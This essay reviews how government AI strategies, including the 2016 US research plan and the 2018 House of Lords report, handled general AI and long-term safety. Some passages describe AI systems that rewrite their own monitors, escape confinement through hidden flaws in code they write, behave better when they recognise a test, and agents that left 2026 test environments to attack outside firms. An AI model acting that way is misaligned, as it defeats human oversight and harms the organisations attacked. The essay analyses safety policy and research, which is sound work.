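Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals. Under another strategy, the plan described a possible starting point, in which one program does the work and a separate monitor assesses whether each action is ethical and legal. If the working program rewrote part of itself, the monitor could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and reject the new one if it did something forbidden. But the monitor can only catch what it was designed to detect, so someone still has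 to state the original goals correctly. A program that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the monitor, unless the designers prevent it from doing so.

Confinement strategies would keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it. The simplest method is to run it on a computer with no connection to the outside world. However, evaluators learn nothing from a system that cannot communicate, and every communication channel is a possible way out. For example, the system might write a useful program with a hidden flaw, which the evaluators then run on another machine. Strict confinement also makes a test less realistic. If a system has never had internet access, its good behaviour during the test is weak evidence of what it would do online.

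Value learning would let a system infer people's values, goals or intentions instead of relying on programmers to write them down. This avoids some goal misspecification, but the same behaviour can come from different goals. A driver might always take the coast road to work, although the motorway is ten minutes faster, because she loves the view or because she doesn't know about the motorway. A navigation system that has only recorded her driving cannot tell which, however many mornings it records. It also needs some information about what people know and what mistakes they make.

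This is the need researchers have since come closest to meeting in practice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. AI companies later used a similar method to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The method gives a system a model of what people approve of, which is close to their values in easy cases. In harder cases, people may approve of an answer because they missed its flaws. The task force had expected industry to neglect some important research, but companies did this work, which had commercial value because a chatbot that does what users want is easy to sell.

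**Value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification** would be mathematically proven to keep a system's goals the same when it changes its own software. A system might have reason to protect its goals even without such a framework, because a version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. But it could still change them by mistake, or alter the part that measures its success, as the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera.

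The word "provably" makes this the most demanding of the four. Suppose a program will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that whatever the new version does will be safe. The new version will take any action that it can prove safe using the same mathematical axioms. To approve the replacement, the old program must prove that anything those axioms show to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent set of axioms cannot in general prove this about itself. The program could approve a new version that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Today's systems raise another problem because they consist largely of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody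 knows how to state their goals precisely enough to prove anything about them.

The needs can also conflict. If a system learns the wrong values and then protects them from change, the mistake becomes harder to fix. People could still be able to change a framework that the system cannot, but the builders would have to keep access for themselves and stop the system from misusing it. The drafters did not ask for research on this or on how to make a machine accept interruption, a topic Bostrom had put on his list for the White House. They also referred to designers' goals in one place and users' goals in another, without discussing what a system should do when the two conflict.

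Tying confinement and value learning to recursive self-improvement was probably a mistake, because both are useful for any capable system, including one that never changes its own code. An agency that considered self-improving machines far-fetched could have skipped the passage.

### The 2019 update

President Donald Trump's administration revised the plan in June 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) repeats the two-sentence passage on long-term safety word for word.

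This is weaker evidence of support than it seems, because officials reprinted the original text of all seven strategies and put their new material in shaded boxes above it. They had asked for public comments in September 2018, and none of the nearly 50 replies called for removing a strategy. They described the old text as still important but warned that some details might be out of date. Nobody objected to long-term safety strongly enough to have it removed, which is some evidence of support after a change of government, but it does not show that anyone in the new administration had thought about recursive self-improvement.

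The shaded box for Strategy 4 is a better guide to what officials cared about in 2019. Most of it deals with attacks on AI systems. An attacker can make small changes to an image so that a system misreads it, slip bad examples into the training data, or get a system to reveal private information it learned from. The officials admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive". They did not mention recursive self-improvement or value alignment, but one new sentence comes close to the older passage by calling for safe methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" that keep pace with the systems' growing capability. This is a slight improvement on 2016 because it asks for containment even before machines can rewrite themselves.

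In the box for Strategy 1, officials renewed the call for research towards general AI and described it as a long-term goal. By 2019, the government had written new text calling for work towards general AI, while most of its text on controlling such systems dated from 2016.

### Whether anyone did the research

Neither edition of the plan assigned the four needs to an agency or gave them a budget. The National Science and Technology Council explained in its covering letter of October 2016 that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to follow their own priorities.

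MITRE (2018), a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the government, criticised this sentence in its reply to the request for comments. It considered the plan technically accurate but thought that such language had limited its effect. It wanted officials to turn each strategy into specific outcomes, name a lead agency for each one, track progress and check that agencies' budgets supported the work. This advice covered the whole plan, but long-term safety had more to gain from it than most topics, because no agency routinely works on controlling self-improving software, whereas the Department of Transportation will work on safe vehicles whether or not a plan mentions them. The 2019 edition still set no research agendas for agencies.

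It did list programmes that agencies had started under Strategy 4. The Department of Transportation had published guidance on automated vehicles, and fourteen companies had released voluntary safety self-assessments by May 2019. IARPA had announced two AI security programmes, SAILS and TrojAI, and the military research agency DARPA had announced GARD, a programme on protecting AI systems from deception. The Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". This work is useful for present systems, and some of it may help with later ones, but none of it was a project on any of the four needs.

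A fuller account, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, followed on 20 November 2019, the date of the White House press release in UCD4IDS's *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019). The report, from the office that coordinates federal computing research, sorts projects by the plan's strategies and then by sector, so long-term safety has no heading of its own. Its summary emphasizes the breadth of federal research, the number of agencies involved and the breakthroughs they had funded, but names no project on long-term safety. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the report covers 23 agencies and presents their activities as highlights. Agencies may therefore have funded work on confinement or value learning that the report omits. But if long-term safety had become a federal priority in these three years, the summary and the 2019 plan would have been natural places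 to mention it.

### The scientists, Congress and the executive order

The Defense Department had meanwhile asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that studies technical questions for the government, about general AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), published in the last month of the Obama administration, described AGI research as a small field whose fame was out of proportion to its size and success. Although AI was in the middle of a revolution, the report found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". ITPro quoted these remarks under the headline *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, which goes well beyond them. A lack of visible progress towards AGI is a reason to think that it is not close, but it does not rule out a threat.

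JASON's account of recent history also weakens its reassurance. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), JASON wrote that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of multi-layer neural networks had "jolted" the field since 2010. If experts did not foresee the last revolution in AI, the fact that they see no signs of the next one is only modest evidence that it is far off.

The FUTURE of AI Act, introduced in Congress in December 2017, would have set up a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on subjects such as competitiveness, jobs and bias. It defined artificial general intelligence as a notional future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviours. Congress did not pass the bill, and the definition would not have obliged anyone to act on AGI. Other definitions used in Washington differed widely. JASON meant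 machines that could do any task a human might do, including physical ones, while the research plan required only the flexibility of human intelligence across a broad range of cognitive domains. A machine that reasoned brilliantly but lacked manual and social skills might be general AI under the plan, but would not meet JASON's definition or the bill's. Whether an official was right to report "no signs of AGI" could therefore depend on which definition he was using.

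Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019, so lists of national strategies usually date the American one to that year. Its main directives, as summarized by the National Science and Technology Council, were for agencies to prioritize AI research, improve access to computing infrastructure and data, lead in technical standards and train workers. None of them deals with general AI or loss of control, and the budget office's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI, which the order required, covered only narrow AI. The adopted American strategy therefore omitted long-term safety, which remained only in the non-binding research plan.

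The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the last of the American bodies, came nearest to making long-term safety a matter of policy. Congress created it in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its members included Matheny and Andrew Moore, who had recommended extensive testing at the White House workshop in Pittsburgh. The commission focused mainly on competition with China and the military uses of AI. But in its final report, published in March 2021, just after the first wave of strategies had ended, it also advised the government to monitor progress towards more general AI and to invest in keeping such systems in line with the country's goals and values.

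### Confinement in 2026

Ten years after the research plan, companies have had serious trouble confining systems during evaluation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's agents left the environment where it was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Neither incident seems to have required a system to rewrite its own software, the condition under which the 2016 plan anticipated a need for confinement.

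The government's response so far has relied on the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor can check whether a company isolates its systems during tests, but it would take research to determine whether that isolation would hold against a more capable system. The government had already listed this research question in 2016.

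## The House of Lords report of 2018 and the British government

Britain's best-known official case for setting superintelligence aside came from Parliament. In June 2017 the House of Lords asked a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee had thirteen members, including its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses and published its findings in *AI in the UK* (2018), a report of more than 180 pages.

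### What the committee excluded

The committee adopted the government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks otherwise requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. It described general AI as having, or at least convincingly simulating, all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and perhaps surpassing them. But it used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise.

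The Lords committee gave two reasons for limiting its report to narrow AI. Recent progress had been in narrow systems, which would probably affect people's lives the most, and there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. For the second claim, the committee cited only the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. Some governments also defined AI narrowly enough to exclude general AI from their strategies, but the Lords' reasons are easier to examine because Parliament published the evidence.

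In their summary, the members wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The rest of the summary covers issues such as prejudiced algorithms, lost jobs and the power that large technology companies gain from their data.

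In the chapter on public understanding, the committee reported that many AI researchers thought Hollywood and the press gave people too negative a view of AI. These witnesses said such stories drew attention to remote threats like superintelligence and away from more immediate problems. Some also feared that the public would turn against AI as it had turned against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and 2000s.

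The combined argument is that general AI has made almost no progress, so its dangers are remote, and that attention to remote dangers distracts from present ones. The committee never stated it in one place, and it attributed the claim about distraction to witnesses. But in its summary, the committee reached the conclusion that the argument would support.

### What the members heard

The committee heard from both sides of the debate at its first session, on 10 October 2017. The witnesses were Wooldridge, Nick Bostrom and Wendy Hall, who was about to publish her review of the AI industry for the government. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalls that he wanted to dispel "some of the crazier ideas circulating". He told the members that recent advances were real but confined to very narrow domains. He said that conscious machines were a Hollywood dream and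 that he saw no path to them. In the short to medium term, he worried about unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons.

Consciousness is separate from general ability, however. Bostrom's argument is about what a machine can do and which goals it pursues, so it would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing. The committee did not confuse the two in its definition, which would include a machine that only simulates human thinking. But it also made the definition very demanding by adding that general AI would be "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". A machine that outdid every living scientist but never understood a joke would not meet that definition, though it could still be dangerous.

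One member, the sociologist Lord Giddens, went further than Wooldridge. In the oral evidence collected by UK Parliament, he agreed with a panel of education experts that a fundamental gulf separates human from machine intelligence, because human intelligence is grounded in society, history and institutions. He thought the gulf "cannot be breached", which would make general AI in the committee's sense impossible. That is a much stronger claim than that nobody had made progress towards it. His colleagues did not include his view in their definition, which allows that machines might equal or surpass people. Even if Giddens was right, machines might still be dangerous, because they could be very capable without being intelligent in the way people are.

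The members' visits gave them a less settled picture. In September 2017, eight of them went to DeepMind's headquarters in London. The committee's note records that the company aimed to build the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. It also records that AI was in its infancy and that no one could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems people might create. The members watched a program teach itself the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games. One of the country's leading AI companies was openly working on the kind of system that the report would leave out, though its stated aim is not evidence that it was succeeding.

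In Cambridge that November, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told the members that there were no good ways to measure the various forms of intelligence and no benchmarks for judging the progress of projects like AlphaGo. If they were right, "little to no progress" was an expert's impression, not a measurement. Another researcher, Sarah Dillon, said that the real issue was systems that were incompetent or whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's, rather than malevolent machines. Bostrom's worry is an extreme version of this alignment problem, so the members had heard a form of it that did not depend on science fiction.

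Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spoke at the same meeting. According to the committee's note, they discussed hackers using AI to personalise attacks on a large scale and the danger of an arms race between countries. The note does not record them discussing superintelligence, but the centre had raised the longer-term problem in writing a month earlier. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, devoted one of three sections to the catastrophic risks that future advances in AI could pose, and another to how governments might reduce such risks or make them worse.

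### Sixty years without general AI

The committee had good historical reasons to be cautious. In the 1960s, some experts claimed that they would solve machine intelligence "within a generation". Disappointment followed in the 1970s, a period many technologists now call the first AI winter. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reporting to Britain's Science Research Council, doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if at all, and no one did so before the century ended. A second wave of enthusiasm in the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. The British government put £200 million into the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing project that included AI, but the programme failed to make the country's computer industry more competitive. By the end of the decade a second winter had begun.

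The members concluded from this history that the excitement of 2018 was unlikely to last indefinitely. Some witnesses expected progress in deep learning to level off once researchers had made the easiest advances. Geoffrey Hinton, who had done more than almost anyone to make the method work, had warned that the deep learning revolution might be ending.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called neural networks a "sterile" area of research, and many of his colleagues agreed for decades. Hinton revived interest in them while most of the field was investing in expert systems. An observer looking for progress at that time would have looked mainly at expert systems and missed the method that later succeeded.

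In its chapter on developing AI, the committee urged the government and universities to support research beyond deep learning, because neglected fields could contribute to "the next big advances". If the next big advance may come from a field that few people are watching, a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that the advance is far away.

A rough calculation suggests how weak the evidence from past failures is. By 2018, researchers had tried and failed for 62 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. If those failures were the only evidence, Laplace's rule of succession would give a way to estimate the chance of success. After *n* failed years, the rule puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For the twenty years after 2018, that is 20/83, or about 24%. This estimate is on the high side, because the rule starts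 by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally plausible. Giving more weight to very low chances at the start gives about 13%. Neither number is a forecast, but sixty years of failure alone cannot make the danger small enough to ignore.

In the month when the Lords appointed the committee, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which uses that design, two months after the committee reported. Within five years, successors of that model could translate, write essays and program. The committee had reported almost no progress on the flexible systems it left out, but such progress soon became very hard to deny. Hardly anyone foresaw this in 2018, so it would be unfair to blame the committee for missing it. Researchers still disagree about how close such models are to general AI.

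### Preparing for a remote danger

Even if general AI had been safely remote, it would not follow that a government should do nothing about it. The White House had at least tried to address this point in 2016, by arguing that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, and by asking officials to monitor progress. The Lords committee set general AI aside without making that argument. Its table of tasks for the new AI Council, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Government Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute ranges from data trusts to conversion courses for students, but includes no monitoring of progress towards general AI, or any other task concerning it.

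The committee was willing to act early on other subjects. Researchers on existential risk had warned it in Cambridge about an arms race in which countries might neglect safety and ethics to get ahead. In its most ambitious diplomatic proposal, the report responded by recommending that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to encourage international co-operation and agree a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI.

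The members also proposed five principles for a national AI code. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the fifth was that "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" should never be vested in AI. This is the closest the principles come to addressing loss of control. It is a useful rule for governments and companies, since they decide whether to build autonomous weapons. But "vested" implies that people hand the power over, while the fear about superintelligence is that a machine might gain it without anyone granting it. A code for designers would prevent that only if they knew how to.

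### Distraction and GM crops

There is some evidence against the claim that discussion of superintelligence distracts the public from present problems. Wooldridge himself thought that dire predictions in the press had done as much to increase interest in AI as the growth in data and cheap computing power. He described the Lords committee as part of the government's response to the AI boom, though the House of Lords appointed it. If he was right about the predictions, warnings about superintelligence helped create the audience for his own concerns about jobs and privacy.

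The committee's work is another counterexample, since its members invited Bostrom to their first session and then spent most of their effort on data, jobs, health and education. Attention may be scarcer in newspapers, where stories about killer robots and biased loan decisions compete for the same page. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the members that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Her remark is evidence of sensationalism, but it does not show that readers who clicked on stories about robots would otherwise have read about loans.

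The comparison with GM crops is even weaker. According to the committee, companies had struggled to explain how the crops would benefit consumers, and people came to believe that large corporations would get most of the benefits. Far-fetched fears were not the main problem in this account. The committee therefore advised businesses to pass on the benefits of AI through better and cheaper services, and playing down superintelligence would not help them do that.

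The witnesses who wanted better publicity for AI also stood to benefit from it, since a hostile public could have made their work more difficult. Others disagreed. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win research grants. The historian David Edgerton warned the government against trying to make people embrace changes "dictated from above". The committee sensibly took a middle course. It wanted ministers to build public confidence and explain the risks, but rejected any government attempt to promote an entirely positive view of AI.

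### The critics and the committee's reply

Bostrom also put his case to parliamentarians outside the committee, at a meeting that two all-party groups held on making AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* reports that he argued general AI could arrive within decades, and that its risks deserved attention even if it was unlikely. He saw deep learning as evidence that AI was widening in scope. Edward Felten, co-chair of the White House subcommittee, also spoke.

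Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had given the Lords written evidence, disagreed with Bostrom. Bryson (2018) accepted that several trends can interact to produce a sudden jump, but argued that many jumps can add up to something like a smooth slope, and that this was the best way to think about AI. Gradual progress would help a government only if it was monitoring AI and had some idea of how it would respond.

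Clement-Jones came close to answering the critics when the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. In his opening speech, he said that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", nor of the blind optimists (Hansard, 2018). Its members knew that widespread use of AI carried risks, but the evidence had led them to believe that people could avoid these or reduce their impact. He also stressed the importance of understanding AI "here and now" and mentioned the committee's limited life.

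Judging from these remarks, the members might have defended themselves by saying that they had nine months and a broad remit, and that the systems already in people's phones and homes raised questions Parliament had barely begun to discuss. They might also have said that a long chapter on superintelligence would have rested on guesses and displaced something more useful.

This is a good defence of the report's priorities, and there would be little to object to if the members had written only that general AI lay outside their inquiry. But by telling readers where the "real" risks were, they also judged the risks they had left out. The reply that people can avoid or reduce the risks is also incomplete. The committee suggested ways to do this for biased algorithms, such as auditing the data, but researchers did not know how to do it for superintelligence, which is why some of them had asked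 for more research.

### Other British reports and the government's response

An earlier parliamentary inquiry had asked better questions about control. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) records a hearing on 24 May 2016, which the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by quoting Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away", but he wanted public engagement to begin at once. He too mentioned GM crops, but drew a different lesson, that nobody had involved the public early enough. His model was the Warnock inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, which had helped create a regulator that people trusted.

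Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils' umbrella body, cited the safety record of driverless cars in California. He thought people should put such fears aside if there was proper testing. Dowd then asked how anyone could be sure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers could prove certain things about fixed software if they were willing to pay for it. He admitted that scientists had no general method of doing this for systems that keep changing, and he called for basic research.

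Dowd had raised the control problem without mentioning superintelligence. Jennings's answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem could wait for general AI, because learning systems were already in use. Four organisations concerned with existential risk, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre, had sent the MPs joint evidence. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) lists Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute among the witnesses that day.

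The MPs published their report on 12 October 2016, which is also the date on the White House report. They thought it was too soon to set specific regulations for AI, but recommended a standing commission to examine its implications and establish principles. The Lords could have made the same distinction between regulation and study for general AI.

The Hall-Pesenti review of October 2017 had a commercial purpose. According to the Lords committee's summary, its recommendations covered skills, research capacity, the adoption of AI and the secure use of data. The AI Sector Deal drew on them, so the funded British strategy grew out of a plan for developing an industry. A review with that purpose was unlikely to discuss human extinction, and its priorities are weak evidence of what ministers thought about the subject.

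The government replied to the Lords in June 2018. In the November debate Clement-Jones called the result a "mixed scorecard". Ministers had agreed that public trust required an ethical approach, and had begun work on data trusts and on bias. He was unhappy with the answers on apprenticeships and on the use of AI in healthcare. He was most worried about the Ministry of Defence, which defended a definition of autonomous weapons that, he said, no other country shared. His assessment did not include general AI or the summit, which had not been held by the end of 2019.

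In October 2020, a Lords committee reviewed what had happened to the recommendations. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the transcript of the first hearing, Clement-Jones repeated a question from three years earlier about the biggest opportunities and risks of the next five years. Wooldridge stood by his 2017 predictions and said the main risk was still the abuse of personal data. He put complacency second, because AI systems were "really brittle" and people might rely on them instead of human judgement. To warn against excitement, he recalled Hinton's 2016 suggestion that there was no point in training more radiologists, and predicted that no radiologist had lost a job to AI since then.

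Wooldridge's judgement was sound for the five years he was asked about. But anyone who thinks general AI is ten or thirty years away will leave it out of an answer about the next five, however dangerous they expect it to be. By asking the same question twice, the Lords made it likely that they would hear little about long-term risks both times. The follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out that December. Its main recommendations concerned co-ordination between departments, public understanding of data, training for regulators and digital skills.

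### From the 2021 strategy to the Bletchley summit

The government changed its position nine months later. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It acknowledged that general AI might sound like science fiction, but said concern about it was not limited to the fringes of the field. It gave the Office for AI the job of co-ordinating how departments assessed long-term safety and risks.

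The strategy contained no programme of research on controlling such systems, and most of it dealt with investment, skills and regulation. But a named office now had to look into the question, which was more than the Lords had asked for. The strategy appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so the popularity of chatbots cannot explain the change. Parliament was also hearing from researchers on extreme risks again. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning took evidence on technology from Simon Beard, who had written the Cambridge submission of 2017, and from Stephen Cave, who had hosted the Lords at the Leverhulme Centre.

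ChatGPT did change the tone. In January 2023, two months after its release, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen of Oxford were among the witnesses for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the university's student newspaper Cherwell, reported that researchers had told MPs AI could "kill everyone". By that September the government had a Frontier AI Taskforce to study the most capable models, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was answering questions in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

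On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. One discussion was about loss of control. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

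The summit was close in form to what the Lords had proposed, though it came almost four years after their deadline. They had wanted governments, companies, universities and civil society to meet on as equal a footing as possible. They had also wanted an alternative to an arms race, and both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration. The Chinese government had written to the committee in 2017 that it hoped for closer co-operation with Britain. But the Lords had in mind a framework for ethical AI in general, while the government in 2023 gave priority to the extreme risks of the most advanced systems.

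More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts also revived the argument about distraction in an open letter just before the summit. They complained that the summit neglected people whom AI was already harming and gave too much influence to large technology companies. The second complaint is stronger, because a government can work on several risks at once but may well write poor rules for companies if it relies heavily on their advice.

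In February 2024 the Lords committee that had questioned Hogarth reported on large language models. Its members thought it highly likely that no existential risk would materialise within ten years, and did not want the subject to distract ministers from opportunities and more immediate problems. But they were more careful than their predecessors. They limited their judgement to a fixed period, accepted that the government had a duty to monitor the risk, and warned that there were no indicators that would reveal a rapid and uncontrollable growth in AI capabilities.

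## Strategies that limited their subject to narrow AI

When officials define AI as narrow AI in a national strategy, they exclude general AI from the discussion of risk without having to argue that it is safe. The strategy's chapter on risks may cover bias, privacy and jobs carefully and accurately, but it will not help readers who need to know about the risks of general AI.

The Lords committee limited its subject to narrow AI in 2018 and published its reasons. Governments that set a similar limit usually explained less. Their definitions could imply that general AI does not exist, that it is not near, or that it is not a concern for policy. Almost nobody disputed the first claim at the time. The second is a forecast, and the third is a judgement about what a government should do, which needs a separate argument like the one the White House offered in 2016.

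### What the definitions left out

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) made the plainest choice to focus on narrow AI. A box in its foreword divided AI researchers into two groups, "strong" and "weak." Strong AI meant systems that match or exceed people's intellectual capabilities, and weak AI meant systems that solve specific problems. The government committed itself to "the use of AI to solve specific problems" and listed five fields, from automated proofs to robotics.

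The box contains no forecast and no reason for the choice. A plan to help small engineering firms adopt AI may not need a forecast, but in the same foreword the government promised to anticipate opportunities and risks "as far as is possible". It also intended to spend about €3 billion by the end of 2025, and the technology could move beyond the definition during those seven years.

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018, defines narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence separately. Narrow AI is "limited to a single task or a set number of tasks", while general AI can complete a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. The strategy states that nobody had yet claimed to have developed general AI and that most experts thought it a long way off, but it names none of these experts. It then covers health, farming, education, cities and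 transport. Its summary states that most discussion of AI ethics derived from fairness, accountability and transparency. According to OpenGov Asia, NITI Aayog's later paper on responsible AI also examined the ethics of narrow AI.

A commentary on the strategy, the World Economic Forum's *India is a latecomer to AI* (2018), shows how easily the distinction can lead to dismissing general AI. It expressed uncertainty about whether Stephen Hawking's warning would prove right, but pointed out that Hawking meant general AI and not the "functional AI" that most discussions were about. That is correct and a reason to discuss the two separately, but the commentary used it to move on to functional AI.

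Norway formally included general AI in its strategy, although no heading in the table of contents concerns it. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described general AI as still a long way off, but added: "Our definition embraces both 'strong' and 'weak' artificial intelligence." Where the strategy left something out, as with the defence sector, it did so openly.

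The minister responsible, Nikolai Astrup, came closer to the problem of control in his foreword. He asked what happens when autonomous systems make decisions that people disagree with and that, in the worst case, cause harm. He suggested transparency, explainability and cautious testing as guiding principles. His question applies to the narrow systems already in use as well as to more general ones.

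Norway took its definition from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission had set up. The group published the first version of its definition paper, *A definition of AI* (2018), in December of that year and the final version, *A definition of AI* (2019), the following April. The first version states that "currently deployed AI systems are examples of narrow AI" and that general AI still faced many open scientific and technological challenges. However, its proposed definition covers any human-designed system that perceives its environment, reasons about it and chooses actions to achieve a complex goal, which would include a general AI as well as a program that reads X-rays.

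In January 2020, the White House budget office's draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) explicitly excluded "more theoretical applications" of strong or general AI from the scope of its guidance to federal agencies. The final version, M-21-06, which the office's director, Russell Vought, signed in November, "focuses on" narrow AI but omits the exclusion. Both versions use a definition of AI from a 2018 law that includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human".

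The exclusion would not necessarily have favoured the makers of general AI, because most of the memorandum urges agencies to regulate lightly. It tells them to avoid needlessly hampering innovation and says they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. By leaving general AI out, the draft would also have exempted it from this advice.

In an appendix to his guidance on narrow AI, Vought briefly described the control problem. He warned agencies that an AI system pursuing its defined goals may diverge from what people originally intended, and told them to consider which "capability control methods" would be available if a high-risk system failed. Bostrom had used the same phrase in *Superintelligence* for ways of limiting what a dangerous machine can do.

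The table sorts what officials and experts wrote in the passages where they defined their subject.

| Document | General AI does not exist | It is not near | It is no concern of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2018 | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by the choice of "weak" AI |
| India, 2018 | Nearly stated: nobody had claimed to have built it | Stated | Implied by the choice of topics |
| EU experts, December 2018 | Stated for systems in use | Implied by the open challenges | Not implied |
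| Norway, 2020 | Stated | Stated | Not implied, as the definition includes it |
| US draft, January 2020 | Implied by "theoretical" | Implied by "theoretical" | Implied by the exclusion |
| US final version, November 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Weakly implied by the focus on narrow AI |

Nobody stated the third claim, although it is the only one of the three that would justify doing nothing.

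### Minds and abilities

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" also caused confusion. Their philosophical senses come from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program would have a mind, and "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to compose replies. People outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the person inside does not understand the questions or the replies. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

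Even if Searle was right that nothing in the room understands Chinese, the room still gives good answers. If someone asked it how to break into a bank's computers and followed the advice, the bank would lose its money. Whether an AI is strong in Searle's sense is therefore irrelevant to loss of control.

The German government avoided this confusion because it defined both terms by ability. NITI Aayog also avoided it at first, using "weak" and "strong" to describe whether an AI is conscious, and "narrow" and "general" to describe its range of tasks. But it then defined superintelligence as AI that is both general and strong and surpasses human intelligence. By that definition, a machine that outperformed every person at every task would not be superintelligent unless it was conscious.

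Later, NITI Aayog wrote that AI was many years from "human like consciousness" and should therefore be regarded as an enhancement to existing processes, incapable of completely overhauling traditional tasks. The next paragraph compared AI to electricity, which shows that a technology can overhaul traditional tasks without consciousness. NITI Aayog also had a better reason for its view, that AI in 2018 could only do what developers had specifically trained it to do. This reason would no longer apply if training became less specific.

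The European experts treated "weak" and "narrow" AI as synonyms, and did the same with "strong" and "general" AI. They wrote that a machine would need, among other things, self-awareness and the ability to define its own purpose to become general. Yet they had just defined general AI as a system that can perform most human activities, and a machine might do that with goals that people gave it.

The AI HLEG experts also pointed out that people set the goals of current systems, but they added that some systems have more freedom to decide how to reach those goals. A system can therefore cause harm while pursuing the goal it was given, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase.

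Self-awareness matters in one practical way, because a system with accurate information about its own situation might recognise a test and behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers can look for this ability like any other, without deciding whether the machine has an inner life.

The American draft combined all of these ideas. Vought described strong or general AI as AI that may be conscious, can match people across many domains, or can improve its own general cognitive abilities. An agency might have had to decide whether a machine was conscious before it knew whether the guidance applied, and there is no accepted test for consciousness.

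### Systems that fit neither definition

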